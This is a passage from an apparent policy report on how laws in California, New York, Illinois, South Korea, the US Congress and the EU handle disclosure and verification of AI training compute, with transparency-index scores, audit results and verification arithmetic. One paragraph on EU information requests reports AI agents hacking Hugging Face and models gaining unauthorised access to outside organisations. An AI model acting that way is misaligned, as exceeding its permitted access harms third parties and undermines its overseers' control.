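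That section does not require a compute figure, so the auditor has no published number to confirm. Compute still matters to the audit because companies must publish transparency reports only for frontier models. Suppose a company publishes reports for two models but not for a third, which it puts at 9×10^25 operations. To determine whether the third model needed a report, an auditor would have to check that total against the company's logs. The bill does not require this check, and an auditor could accept the company's own list of frontier models.

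The audit also cannot catch a company that wrongly puts all its models below the threshold, because such a company would not consider itself a frontier developer and would never hire an auditor. To find it, the state would need outside estimates or information from an employee or a supplier of computing power.

Auditors must describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. The company then publishes a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. From 2028, readers may be able to tell whether an auditor looked at compute records, even if the figures remain secret.

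| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Compute figure in public reports | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Compute figure for the state | Not required | Only if the state office asks for it | Only if the state agency adds it to its form |
| Public list of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
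| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028; a compute check is possible but not compulsory |

Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, because developers release their models nationwide. So if New York alone required developers to publish their training compute, people everywhere could see the figures.

### Why the states do not ask for the number

Neither the findings in SB 53 nor those in New York's law explain why lawmakers left out compute. Both legislatures found a need for mandatory, standardised and objective information from developers, and a compute total would fit that description well. A California Legislature analysis describes SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach" that focuses on transparency. Lawmakers may also have wanted to avoid a fight over trade secrets. But the law lets developers redact trade secrets if they describe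 and justify the redaction, so a developer could have withheld its compute total and readers would still have known that a number existed.

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to disclose a model's exact training compute, or even whether it is above the threshold. The developer applies the test privately, and no one else sees the result unless the company chooses to mention it. This weakens the best argument for omitting the exact total, which is that a state needs to know only whether a model is above the threshold.

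Developers could solve much of this problem by stating, for each model, that training used more than 10^26 operations and listing the activities they counted. This would take almost no effort and reveal little that rivals could not guess. Forecasters would still need actual totals.

Knowing that a model exceeds the threshold will also become less informative. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today but cites a projection of more than 200 by 2030, at which point the threshold would no longer distinguish the largest models.

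### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The rules set a threshold of at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute for "high-performance" AI, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system must also meet every other criterion, including that it represents state-of-the-art technology.

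ZwillGen also gives the threshold in floating-point operations "per second", which would make it a measure of speed. Reaching 10^26 operations per second would take about 100 billion H100s. Cooley gives the threshold as a total number of operations, which is the only version that makes sense for cumulative compute.

Operators of these systems may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life. A draft notice that Baker Botts describes would also require them to submit the results of their safety measures. These duties do not themselves require operators to state a compute total. Submitting results implies that a company has reached the 10^26 threshold, but a company that submits nothing may also have reached it and not met another criterion. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that the criteria cover only a very limited set of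 advanced models.

ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, criticises the compute threshold as blunt in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) and prefers oversight based on performance. The Center for Data Innovation took the same view in its comments on BIS's proposed rule. Requiring developers to disclose their total training compute would not answer this objection, but it would give researchers better data for testing whether compute predicts performance.

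### Proposals in Congress

Several federal proposals also use 10^26 operations as a threshold. A 2025 bill would have required covered developers to hand over code, training data, model weights and architecture details on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Officials could have used these to estimate training compute from the architecture, even if the developer never stated a total. The 2026 federal executive order set no compute threshold for its voluntary scheme and left that decision to the director of the National Security Agency, as Crowell & Moring notes.

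The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, closely followed the state laws but added a revenue threshold for frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong commentary, objected that this would let a laboratory with plenty of capital but no revenue train frontier models without any obligations under the bill.

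The July 2026 text of the next proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), removed that gap. Any company that trains a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a transparency report and report critical incidents, whatever its revenue. The penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued would also apply to small developers, unlike the penalty under SB 53. But developers would not have to state their training compute in either the transparency report or the registration form. The ban on false statements covers only the subjects required in the transparency report, so it would not apply to a false compute total.

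Readers could infer a little about a developer's compute from the bill's spending test. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. At the prices assumed earlier, $1 billion buys about 7×10^26 FLOP. The spending can also cover staff and security, so a company on the public register could have used less compute than that. The test also does not show how the company divided its compute between models.

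The largest companies would have to give licensed "independent verification organisations" access to records, staff and systems. These organisations could examine compute if their assessments required it, and would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) explains that the aim is to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If more efficient training made models below 10^26 dangerous, Congress would have to act before the department could cover them.

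By December 2026, Congress had three main proposals before it: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. None was law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe all three as creating a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. In their comparison, they list no duty to report compute in any of the three.

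The SAFE draft comes closest, as it would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input to limit. To enforce a compute limit, the Center would need each company's actual total and a common rule for counting it.

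## What developers have disclosed since December 2025

Neither the EU code of practice nor the US state laws require developers to publish their training compute, so the public still depends on what companies choose to release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition, came out in December 2025. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40.69, and the average on the compute indicators fell from 51% the year before to 26%.

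The researchers asked 23 companies for a transparency report. Seven agreed, half as many as in 2024. The researchers wrote reports themselves for six others they considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. This brought the total to 13, although it appears as 14 in one passage of the paper. The rest, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined or did not reply. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

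The nine indicators on compute cover the compute used for the final training run, compute including R&D, the length of the run, the hardware, the compute provider, energy use, carbon emissions, water use, and how the company divided its compute among teams.

| Company | Model | Compute points (of 9) | What earned them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 9 | All nine |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 9 | All nine |
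| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | Duration, hardware, provider, division among teams |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 2 | Hardware, provider |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 2 | Provider, carbon |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 1 | Provider |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 1 | Provider |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 1 | Provider |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 1 | Provider |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 0 | – |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 0 | – |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 0 | – |
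| OpenAI | o3 | 0 | – |

Naming the provider is easy, especially for a company that owns its data centres. Excluding that indicator, the 11 companies other than IBM and Writer earned five of the 88 points available to them. The researchers probably didn't overlook much. For the six companies whose reports they wrote, they also ran an AI agent over the same sources, and it found more information on at most one training-resource indicator per company.

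IBM and Writer gave compute totals for both the final run and all the work on the model. Both sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know how a product was made before they build on it. Both also train fairly small models. IBM put the cost of its final pre-training run at $2 million, and Writer put the cost of its compute at $6 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, those sums buy about 1.4×10^24 and 4.3×10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The Index found that the developers least open about compute were those whose models Epoch AI believes used the most.

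### Two companies' reasons for withholding the figure

Google gave an unusually specific explanation. It endorses the Frontier Model Forum's method for counting compute, so it has a way to calculate the total, but it told the researchers that FLOP totals together with parameter counts "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". It also worried that rivals or attackers could reverse-engineer the model by combining the total with architectural details and a summary of the training data.

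Google's argument for withholding these clues is sound when they would be disclosed together. But Google earned no points for basic information about Gemini 2.5, such as its size and architecture, so a FLOP total would have been the only one of these clues it disclosed. Its reasoning supports withholding some of the items on its list, but a company could accept that reasoning in full and still publish the total.

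Anthropic gave the same one-sentence answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying the information was proprietary and withheld to protect the company's competitive position. That answer doesn't distinguish a compute total from, for example, the model's design, though one would be much more useful to a rival than the other.

### What AI21 stopped publishing

AI21 Labs had been the best example of a company that published its training compute in response to the Index. In 2024 it reported using 6×10^23 FLOP, and also disclosed its energy use and emissions. When asked much the same questions about a newer model in 2025, it gave none of these figures and wrote instead that its compute providers have their own sustainability programmes.

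AI21's other answers also became vaguer. In 2024, it gave an exact count for each type of chip. In 2025, it reported "about 1,500 processors", roughly 60% of them from Nvidia, and stopped giving the size of its training data. AI21 released the weights of Jamba 1.6, so anyone can count its parameters, but without a token count or a running time, readers cannot complete either formula for estimating training compute.

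AI21 still came third of the 13 companies, with 66 points, so it remained relatively open overall. It chose to stop publishing these numbers, and nothing required it to continue. In 2025 OpenAI also stopped disclosing a much smaller item, its compute provider, which it had named as Microsoft Azure in 2024.

### How far the new questions explain the fall

The researchers rewrote most of the Index for 2025. They kept nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, derived 36 from old ones and added 55. The fall from 58 to about 41 could therefore reflect harder indicators, a different set of companies or less disclosure. The paper doesn't separate these causes, but its scores can be used for a rough attempt.

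Nine companies appeared in both years, and they averaged 49 points in 2025. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22. Without them, the overall average would have fallen by nine points instead of 17, so they account for about half of the drop. The other half comes from the departure of five companies, the new questions and any real loss of openness.

The paper gives the exact change in score for eight of the nine returning companies, which fell by an average of about six points. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Mistral fell by 37, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14. They all faced the same new questions, so the questions alone cannot explain why Meta and IBM, four points apart in 2024, were 64 apart a year later. However, the new format favoured companies willing to work through it. The researchers supplied a sample answer for each indicator, and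 IBM followed the samples closely in almost all its answers.

The compute questions changed less than most. Only the questions on compute including R&D and on the division of compute among teams covered clearly new subjects. Leaving both out raises the 2025 average on compute from 26% to about 27%, still far below 51%.

Stricter wording may have lowered scores by a few points. A company must now give both the elapsed time and the number of chip-hours to earn the point for duration. Meta reported 7.38 million H100-hours for its two Llama 4 models but got no credit for duration, and none for hardware because it omitted the number of chips. Those GPU-hours still allow an estimate of roughly 10^25 FLOP for the two models together, assuming 40% utilisation. The Index also became more lenient in one respect, because a company that lacks a figure, such as the energy its cloud supplier used, can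 now earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier.

The EU's documentation duties had little chance to affect these results because the researchers chose each company's flagship model as of May 2025, three months before the duties began. The researchers expect the AI Act's mandatory public summaries to improve future scores on training data, but those summaries do not have to cover compute.

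### The audit of October 2026

The Index scores one model per company, so it cannot show whether a developer keeps up its disclosures from one release to the next. *What Carries Forward?*, an audit that Islam and Zaman published in October 2026, examines this question. It covers 41 releases from 17 model families, all with downloadable weights. For 14 of them, the developers also gave substantial access to training code and data.

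The two researchers applied 24 of the Index's 2025 indicators, four of them about compute, and considered only pre-training. They accepted evidence only from the developers' own documents. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and both researchers checked each one against its sources. The second researcher could see the first's decisions, so they could not measure how often two people would independently agree.

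They also compared each release with the one before it in the same family, which gave 24 comparisons. A "gain" is a criterion that only the later release met, and a "loss" is one that only the earlier release met.

| Compute criterion | Releases that met it (of 41) | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the final run | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Duration of the run | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Type and number of chips | 19 | 3 | 4 |
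| Compute provider | 17 | 2 | 4 |
| All four | – | 6 | 10 |

Losses outnumber gains by ten to six, but eight of the losses concern the chips or their owner. The total for the FLOP criterion barely changed because only Cerebras-GPT and OLMo 2, a fully open model, had met it before. OLMo 3 then lost that point but gained one for disclosing which chips it used and how many.

A developer could also lose a point without deleting anything, because the researchers carried an earlier disclosure forward only if later documents made clear that it still applied. A company that trained two models on the same cluster but described the cluster only once would lose the point for the second model. It could keep the point by adding one sentence to the new report saying which of the old details still hold.

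### Why a report with GPU-hours can fail

To meet the criterion for final-run compute, a developer must give a total in a suitable unit, usually FLOP, to at least one significant digit, and explain how it measured or estimated that total. The total must cover every stage of training, which for this audit meant every stage of pre-training. GPU-hours alone are not a suitable unit, because readers still have to convert them into FLOP. Some developers gave GPU-hours or a compute budget without saying clearly which stages the figure covered.

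Meta published both a FLOP total and GPU-hours for Llama 3.1, but the model scored zero because Meta did not explain how it calculated the total. Although the score follows the rule, it puts one of the best-documented large training runs level with a run that has no published figures.

Scorers can also disagree about the same developer. The Index credited DeepSeek-R1 with duration, hardware and provider. *What Carries Forward?* credited DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 is built, with hardware only. DeepSeek's report on V3 gives the GPU-hours and enough detail to work out the length of the run. V3 therefore arguably deserved the point for duration, and the researchers who withheld it were probably reading the criterion more literally.

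The audit's data indicators are more useful for estimating compute. Thirty-seven of the 41 releases met the criterion for training data size, all except Gemma 3 and the three Mistral entries. Anyone can inspect the design of a downloadable model, so outsiders can apply 6 · P · D to most of these releases if they know how many times the developer repeated the data. Only two of the 41 releases came with a stated and explained total, but developers have published enough to calculate one for far more. The calculation covers only pre-training, and the audit excluded post-training.

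The sample probably overstates how much the industry discloses, because nearly every entry needed a technical report to qualify, and models that companies offer only through their own services could not qualify.

### The newest models

Five of the audited releases date from December 2025 or later. The table adds two of Anthropic's closed models.

| Model | Date of document | What is known about disclosure | Source |
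|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | December 2025 | Type and number of chips, and amount of data; no qualifying total | *What Carries Forward?* |
| K2 V2 | December 2025 | Amount of data; none of the four compute criteria met | *What Carries Forward?* |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | The same as K2 V2 | *What Carries Forward?* |
| Ministral 3 | January 2026 | Neither the amount of data nor any of the four compute criteria | *What Carries Forward?* |
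| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | June 2026 | The same as K2 V2 | *What Carries Forward?* |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | No parameter count, architecture, or training data and methods | *Behold Mythos!* |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Training section much the same as in earlier cards | Mowshowitz |

DeepSeek's record is the most disappointing. In 2024 it gave the clearest account of GPU-hours of any large developer, but its V4-Flash report met none of the four criteria. The report may still contain partial figures, as the Llama 3.1 report did. An official total for the larger V4-Pro would show whether that model exceeds the EU threshold.

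Developers who are open about other parts of their work may still not disclose compute. K2 V2's developers met all the criteria for code and data processing but earned no points for compute hardware or provider, although the first K2 had earned points for both.

Anthropic's system cards are long but mostly cover tests and safeguards. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* lists Claude Fable 5's parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed, so its training compute can't be estimated from its architecture. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found that its summary of training did not differ meaningfully from those in previous cards. Since Claude 4 scored zero on all nine compute indicators, the November card very probably has no compute total either.

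A compute total would be especially informative for models that a company updates often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version as an upgrade on 9 November. An upgrade can be a short period of further training on the same base model or a completely new run, and the compute for the two could differ a hundredfold. One total would cover both Fable and Mythos, because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

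For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best public clue is still the company president's remark about the number of GPUs.

### What two companies told investors

MiniMax and Z.ai provided some firmer information in the documents for their Hong Kong listings in January 2026, where they disclosed how much they had spent on compute for R&D. Z.ai, previously called Zhipu AI, was one of the companies that had not replied to the Index's researchers.

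Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used these documents to ask how much of the money went into the final runs of released models. Both companies publish most of their models, so Epoch AI had already estimated the training compute of many of them in FLOP. Denain and Wu converted those estimates into dollars by turning the hardware formula round:

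Cost = C / (H · U · 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The symbols mean the same as in the hardware formula, and dividing by 3,600 turns seconds into hours. For most models they used the H800's 16-bit peak speed. They assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

A run of 10^24 FLOP at 25% utilisation and $2.25 an hour would cost $2.5 million. The cheapest combination of their assumptions gives $1.2 million and the most expensive $5.6 million. To account for this uncertainty, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values drawn from the ranges. In each round, they used the same utilisation and price for all models, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period.

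They also had to match models with the right accounts. A company pays for training months before it releases the model, so they compared each period of spending with the models released during a period that started and ended one quarter later.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Source of the spending figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% | Epoch AI's estimate |
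| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | Listing documents |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | Listing documents |

OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax each spent most of their R&D compute money on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released, rather than on final training runs. For every dollar spent on those runs, OpenAI spent about $10 on R&D compute in total, Z.ai about $8 and MiniMax a little over $4.

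### How firm the ratio is

The percentages are uncertain, but the finding that final runs took a minority share is fairly robust. If utilisation were at the low end of its range and price at the high end, final runs would cost about twice the central estimate. Even then, their share would be just under half at MiniMax and about 27% at Z.ai.

Reinforcement learning could raise the shares further. Denain and Wu put its utilisation at 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. Halving utilisation doubles the cost of the same computation, so the choice of range matters for any model with a long reinforcement-learning stage.

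MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one product. Denain and Wu estimate that training its video model Hailuo 02 cost between $5 million and $51 million. If they leave out the Hailuo family, the company's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two. That figure is too low because the spending total still includes research on Hailuo, but it shows that little can be concluded from the difference between the companies.

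By contrast, the estimate that Z.ai spent 12.3% of its R&D compute bill on final runs is probably too high. The company's disclosed figure of $216 million covers only fees paid to outside suppliers of compute. Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, so its full bill was higher.

These are also shares of dollars, not of FLOP. Chips doing research spend more time idle, between experiments or after failed jobs, so a dollar of research buys fewer operations than a dollar of final training. If final runs achieved 30% utilisation and everything else 15%, Z.ai's 12.3% of spending would be about 22% of its FLOP. Multiplying a published FLOP total by eight to estimate Z.ai's R&D compute would then give almost twice the correct figure.

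Denain and Wu also separate final runs from other work differently than the legal definitions do. They count pre-training and post-training as the final run and synthetic data as other R&D. The EU's definition counts private synthetic data, so under it the models' share would be larger than 9.6%, 22.6% or 12.3%, by an amount only the companies could calculate.

IBM and Writer provide two more ratios, each for a single model. IBM told the Index that an 8-billion-parameter Granite model cost about $10 million: $4 million for processing data, $2 million for searching for good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. Final pre-training was 20% of the total. Writer put the cost of its model at $7 million to $8 million, with about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for R&D. The Index interprets this to mean that the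 final run accounted for 80% of the cost.

The gap between 20% and 80% probably reflects differences in bookkeeping more than differences in research. A company can count an experiment toward one model, divide it among several or treat it as general research, and the Index set no rule. Company-wide spending avoids this problem because it includes all experiments.

Denain and Wu also tested the idea that companies behind the leaders spend a larger share on final runs because they can copy what already works and need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this idea. Anthropic had accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, which would let it train on Claude's answers. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. If the idea is right, a low R&D figure can mean that a company relied on another developer's research, which would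 not appear in its own accounts.

### What accounts can and cannot show about a model

A figure in a listing document is more reliable than one in a model card, which nobody outside the company normally checks before publication. Independent accountants examine the accounts in a listing document, and a company that misleads investors can face legal action. MiniMax also rents all its R&D compute from cloud companies, which have their own invoices.

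But auditors check that a company spent the money and recorded it properly. They have no reason to count operations, and the spending total covers every model and experiment in the period. The accounts also depend on how the company divides costs between research and serving customers, since the same chips can do both.

A small developer's spending can still put an upper limit on its training compute. MiniMax's $141 million would buy about 1.2×10^26 FLOP in 16-bit formats at $1.50 an hour and 35% utilisation, the most favourable of Denain and Wu's assumptions. At those rates, a single model would have needed nearly the whole year's budget to pass California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which is very unlikely. The same calculation for OpenAI's estimated $5 billion gives more than 4×10^27 FLOP, which rules out almost nothing. Financial accounts are therefore least informative about individual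 models at the companies the laws mainly target.

Publicly listed companies do not always disclose this much detail either. Alibaba, Amazon, Google, IBM and Meta, or their parent companies, publish accounts for investors, yet Denain and Wu describe the lack of reliable data on compute spending as the main obstacle to extending their analysis. MiniMax and Z.ai were useful to their analysis because they reported R&D compute separately.

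In March 2026, Denain and Wu hoped that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX would disclose similar figures when they went public. If OpenAI's accounts separated research compute from the cost of running ChatGPT, outsiders could check the $5 billion estimate for 2024. They would still need a model's FLOP total or GPU-hours to work out how much compute it used.

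## August 2026 onward: EU enforcement and the means of verifying a declared figure

On 2 August 2026, a year after the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. Its AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model and order a developer to reduce the model's risks. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or take a model off the EU market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

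The Commission called talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and planned to use its formal powers only if talks failed, but it used them within a month. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, such as evaluating the model and reducing its risks.

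Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. The Commission did not name them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed only that some developers of the most advanced models were among them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Others received nothing because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Euractiv gives the figure of 30 for the questions about copyright, so far fewer companies may have had to answer questions about safety.

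### Whether the AI Office asked about compute

Virkkunen told Euractiv that, on safety, the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, described the questionnaires as mostly about safety and copyright in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Neither mentioned compute. Both were summarising, so the AI Office may still have asked about it, but it was evidently not a priority.

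Later requests concerned particular incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that in November the Commission asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU.

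The AI Office had a reasonable excuse for leaving compute until later, because any developer that knows its model will pass 10^25 FLOP should already have sent a notice with an estimate through the Commission's confidential EU SEND platform. The office would mainly need to ask about models it had received no notice of, or estimates it doubted.

Article 91 of the Act lets the AI Office request all the documentation that developers must prepare, plus "any additional information" needed to assess compliance, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. The Office can therefore ask for numbers that the EU's documentation form leaves out. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not answering. Developers also face fines for incorrect answers, but that threat works only if officials can tell when an answer is wrong.

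### The public list of models with systemic risk

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. It is unclear whether the Commission has published one. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission declined in September 2026 to say which model versions were available in the EU. A complete list would have answered part of that question.

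The list would help outsiders even if it gave no compute figures. A listed model would usually have passed 10^25 FLOP, though the Commission can also designate models on other grounds. If outside researchers estimated that an unlisted model had used 10^26 FLOP, they could ask whether its developer had notified the Commission, or whether the Commission had accepted that the model was an exception.

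Confidentiality is a good reason to leave a model off the list if nobody outside the company knows about it, but a poor one if the model has been released. Dozens of models have probably passed the threshold, so a rival would learn almost nothing from seeing another name on the list.

### Under-reporting and failing to declare a model

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues distinguish two kinds of non-compliance. A developer may under-report, telling the regulator about a model but understating its compute, perhaps to stay below the threshold, or it may fail to declare the model at all. Officials who suspect under-reporting have a figure to check, but those looking for an undeclared model must first work out who could have trained one.

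| Method | What it can catch in a declared figure | What it can catch if no one declares the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two estimates | Large or careless understatements | Nothing | The developer supplies the inputs to both |
| Energy records | Understated chip time | Unusually large consumption at a site | A site's meter also measures other work |
| Cloud providers' records | A total that does not fit the chips rented | Customers with enough chips for a large run | Some developers own their cloud |
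| A map of large clusters | Little | Owners with enough chips for a large run | Capacity does not prove use |
| Benchmark performance | Gross understatements | Released models that score very well | An efficient developer can look dishonest |
| Whistleblowers | Any understatement an employee knows about | Any run an employee knows about | Someone has to come forward |
| Monitoring built into chips | Almost any understatement | Almost any large run on monitored chips | The technology was not ready in 2025 |

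In November 2026, several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about compute. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

### Comparing two estimates on the EU form

Erben and colleagues consider it highly feasible to compare the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates, because the AI Office can already request the inputs. The *Model Documentation Form* covers several of them, including chip-days, total parameters and tokens, but has no field for utilisation or active parameters. A hypothetical model shows how much these gaps affect the estimates.

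Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 600 billion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens. The architecture formula gives 9.0×10^24 FLOP. On H100s using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, the run would take about 263,000 chip-days. The developer could enter these numbers:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | 6.0×10^11 |
| Training tokens | 3.0×10^13 |
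| H100-days | 3×10^5 |
| Training compute | 9.0×10^24 FLOP |

An official who puts the total parameter count into the architecture formula gets 1.1×10^26 FLOP, twelve times the declared figure. For a mixture-of-experts model, this gap doesn't prove that the declared figure is wrong, because the correct result must be lower than 1.1×10^26 and the form doesn't show how much lower.

The hardware formula works better. An entry of 3×10^5 chip-days, rounded to one significant figure, could mean anything from 250,000 to 350,000. With utilisation between 20% and 60%, the run could have used from 4.3×10^24 to 1.8×10^25 FLOP. If the official does not know the number format and allows for 8-bit training, the upper end doubles to 3.6×10^25. The declared figure falls within this wider range, but so would 3×10^25 FLOP, which is three times the EU threshold.

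The comparison can still catch a developer that falsifies one field but not the others. Suppose the model had used 6×10^25 FLOP, which would take about 1.8 million chip-days at the same utilisation. If the developer entered the chip-days honestly, as 2×10^6, but declared 9.0×10^24 FLOP, the two entries would imply utilisation of about 5%. That is far below the normal range and would justify an inquiry, but a developer that also understated its chip-days would pass.

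Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold is sensible for accusing a developer but too high for deciding when to ask questions. A developer could declare 9×10^24 FLOP for a model that used 4.5×10^25, and the gap would be only fivefold. Honest estimates rarely differ by more than a factor of two, so any larger gap deserves an explanation.

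### Why utilisation may not be independent evidence

The AI Office could use Article 91 to ask for the missing utilisation figure, but it would have to ask how the developer measured it. Developers commonly work it out from the number of tokens the cluster processes per second, and from the operations each token should require. In the symbols of the two formulas, that makes utilisation

U = (6 · P · D) / (N · L · H)

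Putting this into the hardware formula gives

C = N · L · H · U = 6 · P · D

The number of chips, the running time and the peak speed cancel out, leaving the hardware-based estimate identical to the architecture-based one. The two would therefore agree perfectly even if the developer had understated its active parameters by half, and an official might mistake that agreement for confirmation.

An independent second estimate needs a measure of activity that does not depend on P, such as records from the chips themselves. Erben and colleagues propose that developers log chip use for the whole run. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, however, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, and logs for every chip would overwhelm the regulator. They suggest that the regulator accept average utilisation, the average number of chips taking part, and the total running time. Logs are also less useful when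 several programs share a chip, because the developer cannot measure each program's utilisation separately.

### A declared figure of 9×10^24 FLOP

The hypothetical model's declared total is 10% below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The Commission allows a 30% margin, so the true figure could be anywhere between 6.3×10^24 and 1.17×10^25 FLOP, and even an honest declaration does not establish whether the model is above the threshold.

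A check by another method does not establish whether training compute exceeded the threshold. An official's estimate of 1.5×10^25 would be above the threshold but only 1.7 times the declared figure, which is a normal difference between methods. An estimate of 6×10^24, below the threshold, would be just as normal.

| Declared figure | Range with a 30% margin | Range if methods differ by a factor of two | Can a second estimate settle it? |
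|---|---|---|---|
| 4×10^24 | 2.8×10^24 to 5.2×10^24 | 2×10^24 to 8×10^24 | Yes, below |
| 9×10^24 | 6.3×10^24 to 1.17×10^25 | 4.5×10^24 to 1.8×10^25 | No |
| 1.2×10^25 | 8.4×10^24 to 1.56×10^25 | 6×10^24 to 2.4×10^25 | No |
| 3×10^25 | 2.1×10^25 to 3.9×10^25 | 1.5×10^25 to 6×10^25 | Yes, above |

For an honest developer, then, the comparison works only outside the range from 5×10^24 to 2×10^25 FLOP. The public estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 9.7×10^24 FLOP, is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

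Good logs could settle many of these cases. If chip records showed 263,000 H100-days to within 1%, and average utilisation between 38% and 42%, the invented model's total would be between 8.5×10^24 and 9.5×10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold. The result would also depend on what the developer had counted, since adding 11% for private synthetic data would bring the middle of that range almost exactly to the threshold.

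The AI Office does not always need to resolve whether a model falls just above or just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, because a model at 9×10^24 FLOP is not much safer than one at 1.1×10^25. Finding a model that used five or ten times its declared compute matters far more, and a rough check is often sufficient for that.

### Energy and cloud records

An official can also estimate chip-hours from electricity, by dividing the energy used in training by the power each chip draws, including its share of servers and cooling. If we assume for illustration that this power is 1.0 to 1.4 kilowatts for an H100, then 7,600 megawatt-hours corresponds to 5.4 to 7.6 million H100-hours. The invented run took 6.3 million, so its chip-days would look right. The official would still have to assume a utilisation rate to convert chip-hours to FLOP.

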